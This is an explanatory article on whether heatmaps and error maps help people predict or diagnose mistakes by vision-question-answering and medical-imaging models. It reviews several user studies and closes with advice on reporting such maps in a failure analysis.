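For the question about the cubes, the investigator has to choose carefully which regions to keep sharp. If only the ball and the green cube stay sharp, only one cube is clear, and the model can answer "green" without applying "behind". Keeping the ball and both cubes sharp avoids revealing the answer. In a plain scene with three large objects, that leaves little to blur, so the model's answer is unlikely to change. An enlarged view of both cubes could still help if the model had misread the green one.

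## What people conclude when they are shown a map

Cropping or blurring a picture can change a model's answer directly, but a heatmap is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Several experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Telling classes and models apart

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with image classifiers for the Grad-CAM paper. In the first, 43 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and identified which kind each map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even Guided Grad-CAM helped only a little.

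In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model. But both kinds of map failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its architecture produces cleaner outlines. Because both classifiers were right on every picture, the experiment also doesn't show whether a map helps people spot a wrong answer.

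Maps were more useful when researchers treated them as a source of hypotheses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. They checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%. Both findings supported the hypothesis.

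### Predicting a VQA model's answers

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps help people predict what a VQA model will do. Each of 280 workers saw 100 images with the same question, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. Others predicted the model's answer from a list of 1,000. During practice, some workers learned after each prediction what the model had done.

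| | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always making the most common guess | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The most common guess in the last column is the model's usual answer to each question.

Some workers also saw an attention map, a Grad-CAM map or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. None of these led to a statistically significant improvement, with or without feedback. The workers were spread over many conditions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Feedback probably helped because workers could learn the model's habits from it, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" One worker who had seen both feedback and explanations commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly".

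The maps did seem to contain some information about failures. A small network trained to predict failures from the question and ordinary image features was right 65% of the time, and replacing the image features with Grad-CAM maps raised this to 73.14%. The network learned from far more than 50 examples, so people might need much more practice to find the same patterns. They might also see patterns that aren't there, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues found easy to do when they tried the tasks themselves.

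### Relevant regions and wrong answers

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, investigated why attention maps don't help. They measured a map's relevance by its rank correlation with the human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected. The more relevant the map, the more often people predicted that the model would be right.

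Maps were about as relevant when the model was wrong as when it was right, with average relevance of 0.31 and 0.32, so a map's relevance is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In one example, the model was asked "What kind of truck is this?" and answered "pickup" instead of "dump". The map highlighted the truck, so people who judged the answer by the map would have trusted it.

Ray and colleagues therefore added a second kind of heatmap, the error map. They trained another network to predict whether the VQA model would fail from the image features, the question, the VQA model's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers. They then applied Grad-CAM to the failure score to highlight the parts of the image that raised that score. In the truck example, the error map highlighted the truck again, this time as a likely source of error.

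In the user test, four groups predicted whether the VQA model would answer correctly. One group saw no map, and one saw an ordinary attention map, averaged over the heads of the last layer. The other two saw an error map with an improved attention map. For one of them, the improved map came from the single head whose relevance best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the other, it came from a network trained to imitate human attention.

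| Maps shown | All questions | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Best head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like attention and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as 30%, but overall accuracy in these results rose by only about 3 percentage points. The best head and error map produced the largest gain, 11 points, on wrong answers. People who saw these maps also doubted more of the right answers, but their accuracy on those fell by only 4.5 points, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of every answer.

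It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the error map, because no group saw an improved attention map without one. The groups also rated different numbers of picture-question pairs, from 450 to 792, so differences between the questions may have contributed to the gain.

### Does an error map give a cause?

An error map signals that an answer may be wrong and highlights part of the image. The second network learned only whether each answer was right or wrong, so nothing in its training distinguished misread colours from misapplied relations. Ray and colleagues suggest that the truck may have been badly lit, complex or similar to something else, and the error map would fit any of these explanations.

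The warning may not come from the highlighted region. Ray and colleagues' project page, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, shows the second network's predictions for 100 randomly chosen examples. The predictions were right in 73 cases, if "kite" for "kites" counts as an error. The network predicted failure for all 14 questions about colour, although the VQA model got seven of them right. It predicted success for all 12 questions where the model answered "yes" instead of "no", or the reverse.

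The second network therefore seems to rely heavily on the type of question. It would probably predict failure for "What colour is the cube behind the red ball?" whatever the scene contained. Even if the warning came mostly from the wording of the question, the error map would still highlight part of the picture, because Grad-CAM was applied only to the image features.

A plain warning might also have helped people more than the maps did. The second network was about 70% accurate, so someone who followed its predictions would have scored about ten points higher than the groups that saw error maps. No group saw the predictions alone.

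Ray and colleagues say they measured how helpful the maps were, not how faithful. They scored maps by how well relevance separated right answers from wrong ones, and showed that a fake map could score 14.51, compared with 4.93 for the real error map. The fake map highlighted the centre of the picture when the second network predicted success and random places when it predicted failure. It contained nothing about how the VQA model had processed the picture.

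### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The conditions that misled people in Ray and colleagues' study still exist, since Liu and colleagues and *Vision Language Models are Biased* both report that current models can attend to the right region and answer wrongly. But the user studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here test related explanations, mostly written text or heatmaps of X-rays. None of them repeats Ray and colleagues' test with attention maps from a current vision-language model, or asks people to identify the cause of an error.

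The closest parallel is a study of written advice, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, compared with 34% without one), but physicians who had been right were much less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, compared with 92% without one). A citation seems to work like a map that highlights the right object, making an answer more convincing whether or not it is correct.

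Doctors also trusted wrong diagnoses in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, a survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026). They showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-ray diagnoses with various explanations. Half the diagnoses were wrong, and half the participants trusted the wrong ones. Heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other explanation, but this comparison is weak because participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis with each type of explanation.

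Written explanations can be worse than heatmaps. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with saliency maps, written explanations, both or neither. The written explanations led to over-reliance, and combining them with maps reduced it. In an experiment with 128 people, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text from a language model to a visual explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. These ratings don't show whether people judged the AI's decisions more accurately.

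*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its model answers questions about scanned documents by drawing a box on the page and then generating an answer from the contents of the box alone. In a test, 17 people judged 88% of the right answers to be correct, but only 9% of the wrong ones.

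This model differs from an ordinary VQA model because a badly placed box was a useful sign of an error. On average, its box covered 70% of the answer's location when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. Participants could also read the page themselves. The test had no group without explanations and only two wrong answers, so it can't show how much the boxes helped. The answer can still be wrong when the box is in the right place. In one example outside the test, the model read "10,596" as "10,646".

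*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning more directly. Participants judged a vision-language model's answers from its written explanations, without seeing the picture. Some also saw a score that combined two checks: whether another model could confirm the details in the explanation, and whether the explanation favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives. On one dataset, the score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. Random scores didn't produce the same benefit. Renaming the score, for example as "AI confidence", made little difference, so people could benefit from the warning without knowing what it measured.

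More faithful maps might not solve the problem on their own. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people used highlighted parts of a graph to predict a simulated AI's decisions, and even fully correct explanations didn't ensure accurate predictions.

A map may sometimes contain little that would help a reader spot errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly maps concentrated on the chest for more than 300,000 decisions by each of two classifiers. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one classifier, decisions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the hospital that supplied the training data, after allowing for confidence, but more often right at two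 hospitals in Hanoi, so a reader who had learned the first pattern would have been misled there.

Mann and colleagues advise against presenting attention-based measures to users as a sign that an answer can be trusted. Someone analysing a failure can still use a map, but the report should make it hard for readers to mistake a relevant region for a cause.

### Reporting a map in a failure analysis

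The report should start with the settings needed to reproduce the map. Next to the map of the failure, it should show a control map made with the same settings and colour scale. For the answer "blue", the control could map the same scene for a question that involves neither cube, such as "What shape is the red object?" If the blue cube is just as bright in the control map, its brightness has little to do with the failed question.

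The report should also include maps for correct answers to similar questions. Without them, readers can't tell whether a pattern is specific to errors. In Ray and colleagues' study, a page of wrong answers with relevant maps would have seemed to show such a pattern, but the maps for correct answers were almost equally relevant.

The examples should be a random sample, drawn before anyone has seen the maps. If a fifth of 100 maps fit an explanation, someone choosing by hand could show 20 convincing examples, while a random sample of 20 would contain about four. The report should give the count as well as the pictures. If the blue cube is the brightest object in 14 of 20 randomly chosen errors, the 95% confidence interval is about 48 to 85%. It also helps if the person recording the brightest object in each map doesn't know which answers were wrong, since knowing the outcome can influence what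 they see.

Finally, the report should list the causes that the evidence hasn't excluded. Suppose an investigator writes:

> The attention map shows that the model answered "blue" because it doesn't understand "behind".

If the investigator has only made the map and run a deletion test, a better version would be:

> The map was brightest on the blue cube, and covering that cube changed the answer while covering an irrelevant object did not. The answer therefore probably depended on the cube. The model may have misjudged the positions, misapplied "behind" or misparsed the question.

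To justify the first sentence, the investigator would have to rule out the other two causes by asking the model further questions.
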